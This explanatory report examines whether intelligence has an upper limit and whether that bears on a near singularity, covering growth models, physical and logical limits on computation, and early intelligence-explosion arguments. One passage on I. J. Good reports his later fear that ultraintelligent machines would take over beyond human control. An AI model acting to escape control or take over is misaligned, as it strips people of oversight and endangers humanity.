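# The hypothesis that intelligence has no limit, and whether it implies that superintelligence is near

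## What the hypothesis says and what it leaves open

The no-limits hypothesis is the view that intelligence has no fundamental ceiling. If it is right, neither people nor any machine they could build would be at the top of the scale. The idea is common in transhumanism, the movement to use technology to take people beyond their biological limits. It usually appears with the idea of a technological singularity, a point at which machine intelligence exceeds human understanding or control. The two ideas have been paired since at least 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would design even better machines.

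By late 2026 several leaders of large technology companies, including Elon Musk, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and Anthropic's cofounder Jack Clark, were saying that the singularity had begun (Kahn, 2026, *Welcome to the singularity*). Whether the hypothesis that intelligence has no limit supports their claim depends on which version of the hypothesis a person holds and what they mean by "singularity".

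The strong form of the hypothesis is that intelligence has no ceiling, so for any level of intelligence, some possible system exceeds it. The weak form is that any ceiling is far above human ability. The strong form implies the weak one, since if there is no ceiling, there is none near human ability, but the weak form could be true even if the strong form is false.

The strong form also requires more than endless improvement, because improvement can continue forever below a ceiling. For example, a series of machines could solve 90% of some set of problems, then 99%, then 99.9%, and so on without end. Each machine would be better than the one before, but none would ever pass 100%.

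All this assumes that intelligence can be measured. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines it as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, a definition drawn from the many that psychologists and others had proposed. This report uses that definition provisionally. It counts only how well a system performs, regardless of how the system works inside, and it gives more credit for performing well across more environments. It also differs from IQ, which ranks people relative to one another and so cannot show the headroom, which is the distance between the best human performance and the ceiling.

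A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Nick Bostrom's early definition, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, explicitly includes scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in intelligence far beyond human level, driven by machines that design better machines, and neither definition requires infinite intelligence.

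"Singularity" is harder to define. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings in the literature. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, uses the strict sense, in which some observable quantity changes infinitely in a finite time. In the loose sense, change becomes so fast that people can no longer follow or steer it. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge meant something like this in his 1993 essay *Technological Singularity*, where he described a point at which "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". So did Clark (2026), in *Import AI 477*, the text of a speech to the International Monetary Fund in Bangkok. His evidence that the singularity had begun was the pace of AI-driven work in mathematics, biology and robotics.

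Hardly anyone defends the strict version as a forecast. Sandberg thought that few people, if any, found it plausible, and Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, is unsure whether anyone in the field expects it. Even Ray Kurzweil, author of *The Singularity Is Near*, doubted that a finite world could yield infinite knowledge. The strict version still matters, partly because, as Sandberg complained, it has led people to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical.

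### Four claims

Arguments that run from the hypothesis to a coming singularity tend to bundle four claims:

1. Intelligence has no ceiling.
2. If there is a ceiling, it is far above people.
3. Engineers, or machines that do their work, can climb a long way past the human level in practice.
4. They will do it soon.

Kevin Kelly's 2017 essay for The Technium, *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, for instance, names unlimited expansion as one of five assumptions behind the belief that superhuman AI will arrive soon. Not every version of the hypothesis combines all four claims. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) criticises a version in which self-improving agents quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. That version includes headroom, feasibility and speed, but leaves open whether intelligence has a limit.

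The claim that intelligence can go far beyond the human level needs its own support, because it is not obvious just from looking at people. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, saw no reason to suppose that humans are close to the limits of intelligence, but little reason to suppose that they are far from them. *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space* (2023) raises a similar doubt about whether there is enough room above human level for exponential improvement. Hutter suspected that people are well below the top but could not rule out that they are already near-optimal at reaching goals. These are admissions of ignorance more than arguments for a low ceiling, and results from tasks in which machines have overtaken people should count for more.

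Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, separates the question of how much more capable than humans AI could become from the question of how easily it could get there. Ord's list of places where progress might stall shows why the two questions differ. One is the limit of intelligence itself, since even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, and could still lose a game stacked against it. Progress might also stall because a solar system has only one star's worth of energy. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may fall far short of the best possible algorithm. Training data may lack what a system would need to learn, or the first self-improving AI may have flaws it cannot fix. Only the limit of intelligence itself would refute the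 strong form, but any of the others could stop a real project.

A loose singularity requires a lot of room for intelligence to improve and a practical way to improve it quickly once the process begins, but it does not require intelligence to be unlimited. Hutter thinks the laws of physics probably forbid a strict singularity, though he would accept turning the whole planet into the best computers physics permits as a fair approximation, because it would change the world so much. Ord gives a less extreme example, in which AI merely speeds up its own development by a constant factor of ten, so that each year brings a decade's worth of progress at the human pace.

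A strict singularity needs everything a loose one needs, and it also needs intelligence to have no limit. Neither kind has to come soon, since one that arrived in 2400 would still be a singularity.

### The growth equation

A standard way to model self-improvement is to let the rate of progress depend on the level already reached:

dI/dt = c·I^k

Here I is intelligence on some numerical scale, dI/dt is the speed at which it rises, and c is a constant that sets the overall pace. The growth exponent k measures how strongly present capability feeds back into further improvement. Doubling I multiplies the speed by 2^k.

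If k is 0, a more intelligent system improves no faster than a less intelligent one, and the graph is a straight line. If k is between 0 and 1, progress speeds up but stays slower than exponential. If k is 1, doubling the level doubles the speed, and growth is exponential. If k is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period.

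The table starts every curve at I = 1 and sets c to 0.1 a year.

| k | Level after t years | After 10 years | After 100 years | Years to reach 990 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 + 0.1t | 2 | 11 | 9,890 |
| 0.5 | (1 + 0.05t)² | 2.25 | 36 | about 609 |
| 1 | e^(0.1t) | about 2.7 | about 22,000 | about 69 |
| 2 | 1/(1 − 0.1t) | infinite | – | 9.99 |

In the bottom row, where k = 2, the climb from 1 to 2 takes 5 years and the climb from 2 to 4 takes 2.5. Each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so all the doublings together take 10 years.

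All four curves eventually pass any level, so all are consistent with the strong form, but they reach very different levels over the next century. Even k above 1 does not guarantee an early date. A curve that starts at 1 reaches infinity after 1/(c·(k − 1)) years. With the same c, that takes a century if k is 1.1 and a thousand years if k is 1.01.

Unlimited but slow growth could be physically possible. Sandberg points out that a civilisation spreading through space at the speed of light would control a volume that grows at most with the cube of time. If intelligence rose in proportion to the matter within reach, k would be 2/3, and intelligence would keep growing forever at a falling percentage rate.

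Ord points out that a strict singularity is harder to reach if AI improves in rounds, as it does in practice, rather than continuously, as the equation assumes. In each round, a system helps to design its successor, engineers train the successor, and the successor starts on the next one. If rounds have a fixed length, only finitely many fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so the total stays finite however steeply the gains rise. With k = 2, growth is then doubly exponential, which is still extremely fast.

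Intelligence can reach infinity in a finite time only if the rounds of improvement shrink toward zero quickly enough. Ray Solomonoff's 1985 model had this property. If computing speed doubles after every two years of research, and the researchers are programs running on those computers, the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit within four years. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could cut the time per round to nearly zero, given how long it takes to build chips or train models. If he is right, there would be no strict singularity even if intelligence had no limit.

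The value of k also depends on the scale. Ord gives the example of chess, where computers' Elo ratings have risen roughly in a straight line. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, so the same progress is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent.

Taking the logarithm of a measure that goes to infinity still gives infinity, but other changes of scale can give a finite limit. Suppose a machine's error rate on some set of tasks falls to zero on a certain day. Its mean time between failures becomes infinite, but its reliability only reaches 100%. A strict singularity in a single measure therefore need not mean unlimited intelligence.

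### Bounded and fast, unbounded and slow

The usual model of growth toward a ceiling is the logistic curve, dI/dt = r·I·(1 − I/K), where I is intelligence, K is the ceiling and r is the initial growth rate. While I is much smaller than K, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As I approaches K, that term approaches zero, and so does the growth rate.

Such a curve with a ceiling of 1,000, a starting level of 1 and a growth rate of 1 a year passes 990 after about 11.5 years, then approaches 1,000 without ever reaching it. The straight line with k = 0 has no limit, but it takes 9,890 years to reach 990. If 1 stands for the best human performance and 990 for a superintelligence far beyond it, superintelligence arrives within a dozen years on the curve with a ceiling, but takes longer than recorded history on the line without one.

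Part of that gap comes from the logistic curve's faster start. Cutting its rate to 0.1 a year, to match c, raises its time to reach 990 from 11.5 years to 115, still far less than the line takes. At 0.001 a year it would take 11,500 years, longer than the line, so a ceiling does not make progress quick either. The k = 2 curve has no ceiling and reaches 990 in just under ten years. Whether intelligence has a ceiling is therefore logically independent of whether superintelligence is near.

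Ord also points out that models that run off to infinity can fit well for a long stretch even if a ceiling eventually bends the real curve away from them. On the k = 2 curve, the level after nine years is only 10. A ceiling at 1,000 that damps growth as in the logistic curve would have slowed growth by about 1% at that point, too little to show up in any rough measurement of intelligence. Someone living through those nine years therefore could not tell whether the ceiling existed. By the end of the tenth year, the level runs off to infinity without the ceiling but reaches only about 180 with it.

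### What a believer might infer

Accepting the hypothesis could still bear on a singularity in three ways. First, it could be evidence that one is possible. A strict singularity requires that intelligence have no ceiling, so granting this removes an objection. Granting the weak form does the same for a loose singularity. How much this should change someone's estimate depends on how much of their doubt came from the ceiling. For example, someone might put the chance of large headroom at 80%, and the chance of a loose singularity at 50% if the headroom is there and zero otherwise. Their overall estimate is then 40%. Persuading them of the weak form raises it to 50%, and their remaining doubt is all about feasibility.

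The hypothesis offers very little evidence about the date, because it fixes neither c nor k. If the same person gives a 10% chance to a singularity within ten years, provided the headroom exists, accepting the hypothesis raises their estimate for that decade from 8% to 10%. The estimate rises only because one reason a singularity might never happen has been ruled out. The hypothesis does not make an early date more likely relative to a late one.

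The hypothesis could also work as a belief that changes what people do, even if it is false. In August 2026 Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, told their investors that the world had entered the singularity on 1 January and that they had been "operating on that basis" since. Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, reports that Altman, on a podcast released on 6 December, said humanity was on the eve of the singularity. He called for governments to limit how intelligent models may become relative to people. He also wanted limits on the speed and extent of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Limiting models' intelligence in this way makes sense only if they could otherwise climb well past human level, which is the weak form of the hypothesis. Such beliefs could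 hasten a singularity if companies that expect one put more money into AI, or delay it if governments that expect one forbid the last steps towards it.

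## Limits that physics and logic set on computation, from 1961

A system that achieves goals in many environments must use matter and energy to take in, store and process information. Since 1961, physicists have calculated how much computation is possible with a given amount of matter and energy. Logicians had already shown that no computer, however large, can answer certain questions. These results are an obvious place to look for a limit on intelligence, if one exists.

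### Heat, speed and memory

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out the least heat a computer must give off when it erases a bit. Erasing a bit sets it to 0 whatever it was before, so two possible starting states end up as one. The laws of physics never merge two states of a closed system, so the lost information must go either into another bit or into the random motion of molecules, which is heat. The minimum heat is k_B·T·ln 2 per bit, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature, or about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature.

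Today's chips use far more energy than this minimum. In *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, Takahashi (2023) estimates that a modern computer uses about 10^-17 joules to switch a bit, some 3,500 times Landauer's figure. He estimates that the brain does about 10^16 calculations a second on 10 watts. If each calculation erases about 33 bits, the upper end of his range for ten-bit arithmetic, a 10-watt machine at the limit could do about 10^20 a second, ten thousand times his figure for the brain. Beyond that point, a conventional computer at room temperature could only go faster by using more power.

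Hans Bremermann, a mathematician and biophysicist, proposed a limit on the speed of computation in 1962. He divided the energy in a piece of matter, mc², by Planck's constant, h, which gives about 10^50 bits a second for a kilogram. He based his reasoning on the uncertainty principle, which critics said he had misread, according to the MIT physicist Seth Lloyd's 2000 paper *Ultimate physical limits to computation*.

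Margolus and Levitin proved a firmer limit in 1998. *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* showed that a system's average energy limits how many distinct states it can pass through in a second. A computer takes a step when its physical state changes into one that a measurement could reliably distinguish from the old one. In quantum mechanics, a state is a combination of parts with different energies, and each part oscillates at a frequency proportional to its energy. The new state is fully distinguishable once the parts have drifted so far out of step that it has no overlap with the old one. With less energy, the parts oscillate more slowly and the change takes longer.

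The proof is short. If p_n is the share of the part with energy E_n, the overlap after time t is

S(t) = Σ p_n·e^(−i·E_n·t/ħ)

where ħ is h/2π. Margolus and Levitin used the fact that cos x is never less than 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x) when x is zero or more. Applying this to every part and adding up, they found that the real part of S is at least 1 − 4Et/h plus 2/π times its imaginary part, where E is the average energy above the lowest possible level. A complete change requires S to be zero, so both its real and imaginary parts must be zero. That leaves 0 ≥ 1 − 4Et/h, so t is at least h/4E.

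That minimum time applies to a flip between two states. In a long sequence of different states, each step takes at least twice as long, so one extra joule adds at most about 3 × 10^33 operations a second. An older bound used the spread of a system's energy instead of its average. It set no firm limit on a machine with a fixed average energy, because the spread can grow without limit while the average stays the same.

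The limit has held up since. Levitin and Toffoli (2009), in *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics*, combined the two bounds and proved that real states can come arbitrarily close to the combined bound. *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) extends the analysis to noisy systems. A noisy system that has some chance of being in each of its possible states can never run exactly at the limit.

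Physics also limits memory. Jacob Bekenstein argued in 1981 that a sphere of radius R containing energy E can hold at most 2πRE/(ħc·ln 2) bits. He reasoned from black holes, whose entropy grows with their surface area. If a small object could hold more information than this, dropping it into a black hole could lower the total entropy of the universe, which would violate the second law of thermodynamics. For a kilogram of matter in a one-litre sphere, the bound is about 1.6 × 10^42 bits.

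### One kilogram at the limit

Lloyd combined these limits in a thought experiment, the "ultimate laptop", a one-kilogram, one-litre computer that puts all its energy into computing. That energy is mc², about 9 × 10^16 joules. Since a flip takes at least h/4E, the machine can perform at most 4E/h operations a second, or 5.4 × 10^50. Dividing the work among many processors does not change the total, because a million processors would each get a millionth of the energy and run at a millionth of the speed.

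Lloyd estimated that a kilogram's worth of energy, held as radiation in a litre of space, could store about 2 × 10^31 bits, based on the number of states it could take. This is far below Bekenstein's bound, which only black holes reach.

Nobody could build such a machine with any known technology. To use its full energy, it would have to turn its matter into radiation at about 600 million degrees, and Lloyd compares its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. Correcting errors would also produce heat. Even with one error in every 10^10 operations, the laptop would need 4 × 10^26 watts of power, roughly the output of the Sun.

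His figure for ordinary matter is more useful. A kilogram contains about 10^25 atomic nuclei. If each one stored a bit and flipped it 10^15 times a second, the kilogram would perform 10^40 operations a second without exploding. It would still be awkward to use, because reading just 10^23 bits one after another, at 10^12 bits a second, would take thousands of years.

A common estimate for the human brain is 10^15 to 10^16 operations a second. The ultimate laptop would be about 10^35 times as fast, and the ordinary-matter version 10^24 to 10^25 times as fast. The comparison is loose because one brain operation might correspond to hundreds of elementary bit flips, but adjusting for that would shrink the gap by a factor of only 100 to 1,000.

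A factor of 10^35 is about 116 doublings, which would take 87 years at one doubling every nine months. The roughly 80 doublings to Lloyd's figure for ordinary matter would take 60 years. Hardware alone improves more slowly. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), puts the gain in computing per dollar at about 1.5-fold a year over six decades. If computing per kilogram rose at that rate, 116 doublings would take about 200 years. Exponential growth would therefore reach the physical limits within a few lifetimes if engineers could sustain it.

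Builders can also add more mass, but signals can't travel faster than light, so they take longer to cross a larger computer. Even inside the ultimate laptop, a bit can flip about 10^10 times while a signal crosses the case, so most of the machine has to work on separate pieces of a problem. Light takes about 0.04 seconds to travel the Earth's diameter. Takahashi puts the brain's response time at about 0.1 seconds, so a computer the size of the Earth could in principle react as a whole about as fast as a person. A computer that filled the Earth's orbit would need more than 16 minutes to send a message from one side to the other.

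Such a mind could place copies of itself wherever it needed quick decisions, but the copies would have to act without one another's latest information. Takahashi cites theorems on distributed computing which show that copies cannot stay fully consistent if they must keep answering when their connections fail. A bigger mind can therefore think more in total, but only a limited part of it can contribute to a decision that must be made in a tenth of a second.

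### Why more computing is not the same as more intelligence

None of these figures measures intelligence, which depends on the program a system runs. In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd treats every physical system as registering and processing information. By that standard, a kilogram of hot gas performs a vast number of operations a second, but it has no intelligence.

Even with a good program, the benefit of extra computing depends on how fast the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with its size, n. The table shows what a machine could do with 10^35 times more computing in the same time.

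| Steps needed for size n | Largest solvable problem |
| --- | --- |
| n | 10^35 times larger |
| n² | about 3 × 10^17 times larger |
| n^10 | about 3,200 times larger |
| 2^n | larger by 116 |

The last row describes a search that tries every combination of n yes-or-no choices. If a machine's computing power grew by the factor that separates a brain from the ultimate laptop, it could handle 116 more choices, going from 50 to 166, for example. Takahashi infers that on many problems an agent gets only logarithmic gains from more computing, so it would need an enormous hardware advantage to be sure of out-predicting its rivals.

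Better algorithms, however, can raise performance with no new hardware. Genewein and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress cuts the computing needed for a given level of AI performance by a factor of about three each year. Algorithms for some very old problems can also still be improved. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) lists results that an OpenAI model found that autumn, including a way to multiply two n × n tables of numbers in about n^2.25 steps, where the best earlier methods needed about n^2.37.

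Some obstacles come from missing information rather than a lack of computing power. The essayist Reginald Raye, in *Universal Limits on Intelligence*, points out that most traces of the past no longer exist, and that observation alone cannot distinguish between some causal explanations. Forecasting chaotic systems such as the weather also requires measurements whose precision increases exponentially with the length of the forecast.

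### Questions that no program can answer

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can work out, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a program, H, existed, someone could use it to write another program, D. D would take the text of any program and use H to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. D would then run forever if H's answer was "stops", and stop if the answer was "runs forever". If D received its own text, it would do the opposite of whatever H answered about it. H's answer would be wrong either way, so H cannot exist.

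Kurt Gödel had proved a related result in 1931. For any consistent set of axioms that a computer could list and that is strong enough for basic arithmetic, some true statement about whole numbers has no proof from those axioms.

Rice's theorem extends Turing's result to every nontrivial question about a program's behaviour. It rules out a single method that works for every program, but not methods that work for a great many. Engineers already prove that particular programs behave as intended, especially programs they wrote with a proof in mind. Raye goes further than the theorem in concluding that a superintelligence could find out what another one will do only by simulating it, which would take at least as much computation as running the original.

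Turing's and Gödel's results apply to people too, unless human thought does something that no computer could imitate. They therefore give no reason to think that machines will stop at the human level, and they do not set a maximum level either. A mathematician can add Gödel's unprovable statement as a new axiom, which gives a stronger system with an unprovable statement of its own, and can repeat this forever. Logic alone therefore allows endless improvement, at least in mathematics, because for every reasoner whose methods a computer could reproduce, there is a possible one that can prove more. Whether that amounts to ever more intelligence depends on how much weight the extra theorems get in a measure of intelligence. Each new axiom also takes up memory, which physics limits.

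### Problems that take too long

Far more problems can be solved in principle but may take too long. A problem is in the class P if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size. The class NP contains problems whose solutions are quick to check, such as fitting a school's lessons into a timetable without clashes. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so a fast method for solving one would give a fast method for all of NP. Most experts believe that no such method exists, meaning that P differs from NP.

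Raye notes that if they are right, the limit holds for every possible reasoner. A superintelligence might know better shortcuts than people do, but none of its methods would solve every case quickly.

By late November 2026 nobody had published a proof that P equals NP or that they differ. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, warn that a solution could endanger everything from bank transactions to nuclear secrets, but only a proof that P equals NP, and one that gave a practical method, would do that. One reason to believe that P and NP differ is that many people have looked for a fast method and failed. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a blog post by a theorist, cites these failures but gives more weight to the fact that a single success would make all of NP easy. The post adds that for some related conjectures,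 failed attempts were the only evidence available.

Evidence of that kind can mislead, as researchers found in October 2026. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis, which concerns 3-SAT, a standard NP-hard problem. The problem is to decide whether n variables can each be set to true or false so that they satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. The hypothesis was that this takes time at least 2^(cn), for some fixed c above zero. On 26 October OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had disproved it (AFP, *Shock, vindication, regret*, 2026). A month later, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported a simpler disproof.

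The new method is still slow. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), its running time for a formula with n variables is roughly 2 to the power of n·(log log n)/√(log n), up to a constant factor in the exponent. If we ignore that constant and use base-2 logarithms, the factor multiplying n is about 0.97 for a million variables. It falls to 0.66 only at 2^100 variables, too many for the formula to fit in the ultimate laptop's memory. So 3-SAT does not need fully exponential time, but the saving matters more to theorists than to people solving practical problems such as timetabling.

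After this, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson lowered his confidence that P differs from NP from 97% to 95%. A month later, AI models proved an algebraic analogue of the conjecture, VP ≠ VNP. They showed that no polynomial number of additions and multiplications is enough to compute the permanent, a function of a table of numbers. Aaronson then raised his confidence to 96% (Aaronson, 2026, *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*).

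Some problems are certain to require exponential time. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that perfect play in a version of chess on an n × n board takes time exponential in n, whether or not P equals NP.

### The Unique Games proof

Someone who cannot find the best solution quickly might settle for a good one. The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, is about how good a quickly found solution can be.

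Suppose every node in a network needs one of k labels, and each link has a rule that pairs every label at one end with exactly one label at the other. If all the rules can hold together, finding the labels is easy, because choosing a label for one node determines the rest. Khot conjectured that the problem becomes hard when even a tiny share of the rules must fail. For any small fraction ε, given enough labels, it would be NP-hard to tell a network where at least 1 − ε of the rules can hold together from one where at most ε can.

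On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the conjecture, with a version for the proof checker Lean. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years, told Aaronson, her husband, that the proof relies on a completely new kind of code with a strange recursive construction. Specialists had not expected a proof so soon. The theorist who wrote Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) thought in January that one would take another 10 to 20 years.

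The practical meaning is clearest for a problem called Max Cut, which is to divide the nodes of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A random split puts half of the links between the groups on average. In 1995 Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a fast method that always gets at least about 87.8% of the best possible number. It uses semidefinite programming to solve a relaxed version of the problem, then rounds the result to an actual split.

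The Unique Games proof implies that achieving any better guarantee is NP-hard, and OpenAI's papers also prove this directly for Max Cut and a large family of similar problems. If P differs from NP, no reasoner of any kind has a fast method that guarantees even 88% on every network. In that case, the method people found in 1995 already has the best possible worst-case guarantee for this task.

That still leaves a lot of room to do better in practice. The 87.8% is the guaranteed minimum even for the hardest networks. A clever solver can often get closer to the best cut when a network has structure it can exploit, and it can solve small cases exactly by brute force. The theorem rules out a fast method that guarantees a better result in every case, but an intelligent system mainly needs to do well on the cases it encounters.

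### Ways around the limits

Defenders of the strong form can try to escape the limits altogether by appealing to hypercomputation, which means computing what no Turing machine can. In certain solutions of Einstein's equations, called Malament–Hogarth spacetimes, a computer could run for an infinite time while an observer receives its answer after a finite wait. The observer could find out whether any given program ever stops. No one knows whether such spacetimes exist, and the computer would also need unlimited memory. Raye replies that hypercomputation would only move the limit. Turing's argument also applies to the new machines, which cannot decide in general whether machines of their own kind will stop.

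Quantum computers are a more realistic hope, and they solve some problems much faster than ordinary computers. But they obey the same limits on energy and memory. They also cannot answer Turing's undecidable questions, because an ordinary computer can simulate them, though slowly. Most theorists also doubt that they could solve NP-hard problems quickly. Aaronson keeps a reminder on his blog that they "won't solve hard problems instantly by just trying all solutions in parallel".

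Landauer's limit applies only to steps that lose information, and in 1973 Charles Bennett showed that any computation can be done without them. His reversible computer keeps a record of each step, copies out the answer, and then runs backwards to clear the record without losing information. This takes extra time and memory. According to Lloyd, engineers have built reversible circuits that give off considerably less heat than conventional ones. Correcting errors still discards information, however, and the Margolus–Levitin limit on speed applies to reversible machines too.

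The best reply in defense of the weak form is that useful work rarely needs exact solutions. A computer can beat every living person at chess without playing perfectly, and a delivery firm saves money with any route shorter than last year's. People use rules of thumb for NP-hard problems, so a machine with better ones would outperform them even if neither could solve the problems perfectly. Raye lists many limits and rules out omniscience, but he accepts this argument and thinks that better use of existing computers could produce knowledge that nobody can yet imagine.

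### What remains of the two forms

Physics refutes the strong form of the hypothesis for any bounded region of space. A region that can hold at most I bits has at most 2^I distinguishable states. A machine's starting state, including its program and the contents of its memory, has to be one of them, so at most 2^I different machines could fit there. That number is enormous for a litre of space, but it is finite, so on any scale of intelligence there is a highest score that no machine in the region can exceed.

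Packing more energy into the same space helps only until the region collapses into a black hole. A one-litre sphere collapses at about seven times the mass of the Earth, when it holds roughly 7 × 10^67 bits.

This argument does not apply to a machine that can keep expanding. Whether such a machine has a limit depends on cosmology. Lloyd applied the same limits to the universe and got finite totals for the bits it can hold and the operations it can have performed so far. Raye points out that most of the universe can never be reached. If so, everything a civilisation could ever gather lies in one bounded region, and the strong form is false for every system anyone could build. The strong form might be true in a universe where reachable space and energy grew without end.

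The weak form of the hypothesis is consistent with these limits. The physical limits are at least 24 powers of ten above the brain, less a few because the comparison is loose, and the logical limits constrain people as much as machines. But this is far from proof. Max Cut shows that a task can have no room for improvement even when hardware could still improve enormously, and we can't determine from physics or complexity theory how many of the tasks people care about are like that.

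## Self-improving machines and transhumanism, 1965 to 2008

The laws of physics allow machines to far surpass the human brain. I. J. Good took this for granted in 1965, when he gave the first full argument for an intelligence explosion. Over the next four decades, other writers added equations and dates to his argument, and transhumanists built a philosophy around overcoming limits. Not all of them expected a singularity, and those who did disagreed about its cause.

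### Good's argument

Good had broken German codes at Bletchley Park alongside Alan Turing, and the two men used to talk there about intelligent machines. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes any person, however clever, at every kind of intellectual work. His argument takes only two sentences, but it has four steps:

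1. An ultraintelligent machine is far better than any person at all intellectual work.
2. Designing machines is intellectual work.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, so there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

The first three steps are coherent, but the fourth needs another premise, because a machine that designs better than people do may not be able to design anything better than itself. Suppose people are at level 1 on some scale, the ceiling is at 100, and engineers build a machine at 100. It would meet Good's definition, but the best machine it could design would be its equal.

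The argument therefore requires room for improvement beyond the first ultraintelligent machine as well as beyond people, but that room can be finite. If the limit were 10,000 instead, the machine and its successors could still improve a hundredfold before reaching it, which most people would call an explosion.

Good's best-known conclusion requires even weaker assumptions about the limits of intelligence. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. This could be true even if the machine had already reached the upper limit of intelligence, since it would still be better than people at inventing things.

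Good's argument that machines could surpass human intelligence rested on a guess about cost. In 1962 B. V. Bowden had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the price. He expected computers to send pulses about a million times as fast as the brain, though he thought the brain's ability to do many things at once might cancel much of that advantage. He also noted that a whale has about three times as many neurons as a person, and joked that some whales might be ultraintelligent.

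Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, has objected to the fourth step on other grounds. Even if a machine could always design a better one, each improvement might take more effort than the last. Its example is chess, where computing power and algorithms both improved exponentially for more than 30 years but the ratings of programs rose only linearly. The example is weak because, as Ord noted, chess ratings are logarithmic, but Good did leave out how much work each improvement takes.

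Good's paper opened with the claim that the survival of man depended on building an ultraintelligent machine soon, but he later became pessimistic. According to Barrat's *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Good's longtime assistant recalled that he had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion. In an autobiographical note from 1998, Good wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. He still thought such machines were possible, but he no longer believed people could control them.

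### Ever-shorter doublings

Ray Solomonoff, who had attended the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that launched AI as a field, put the feedback into equations. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, imagined a time when machines could do the work of human computer scientists and money could buy more of them every year:

dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

Here c is the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, and x is the amount of computing that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is the yearly spending on machines. If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community.

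The first equation says that the community grows as fast as money can buy machines. The second says that the percentage rate at which computing gets cheaper is proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff set A to 0.1733 so that a community of constant size 1 would halve the price of computing every four years, which was the pace he saw around him. Together the equations give

dc/dt = A·(c² − 1)/2 + R

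Once c is large, it grows in proportion to its own square, so the growth exponent is 2 and c reaches infinity on a finite date. With R at 0.1, this takes about 11 years. Most of the growth comes at the end. The community takes more than five years to double and nearly ten to reach ten times its original size, and it passes 100 times its original size only about six weeks before c becomes infinite. Spending ten times as much shortens the wait to between four and five years, and spending a tenth as much lengthens it to about 21.

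Solomonoff guessed that hardware equal to a human brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines would have cost $100 billion then, but only $100 million after 40 more years of falling prices. Someone who spent $10 million a year from 2025 would reach the infinity in about 2036, if the software existed by then.

He wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations have stopped being valid, so he did not take the infinity literally. He thought the scientific community would very likely grow a hundredfold in those 11 years, and even that would give people a century's worth of discoveries in a single year.

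Eliezer Yudkowsky popularized the series of doublings that take two years, one year, six months and so on, and all fit within four years. He published *Staring into the Singularity* in 1996, at 17, and later cofounded the Singularity Institute, a research group on the effects of advanced AI. Papworth (2005), in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, quotes the central passage, in which Yudkowsky put the singularity in 2021.

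The later terms of the series add very little time. After ten doublings the machines are 1,024 times as fast, and less than a day and a half of the four years remains. A ceiling at a thousandfold speed-up would therefore prevent infinite speed but hardly affect the first ten doublings.

A much more important assumption is that every doubling needs the same amount of work. Solomonoff makes it by keeping A constant, and Yudkowsky makes it by allowing two years of research for each doubling. The next table shows what happens to Yudkowsky's series without this assumption.

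| Work for each doubling, relative to the one before | First four doublings (years) | All doublings together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 4 years |
| 1.5 times as much | 2, 1.5, 1.13, 0.84 | 8 years |
| 1.9 times as much | 2, 1.9, 1.81, 1.71 | 40 years |
| Twice as much | 2, 2, 2, 2 | No finite total |
| 3 times as much | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.75 | No finite total |

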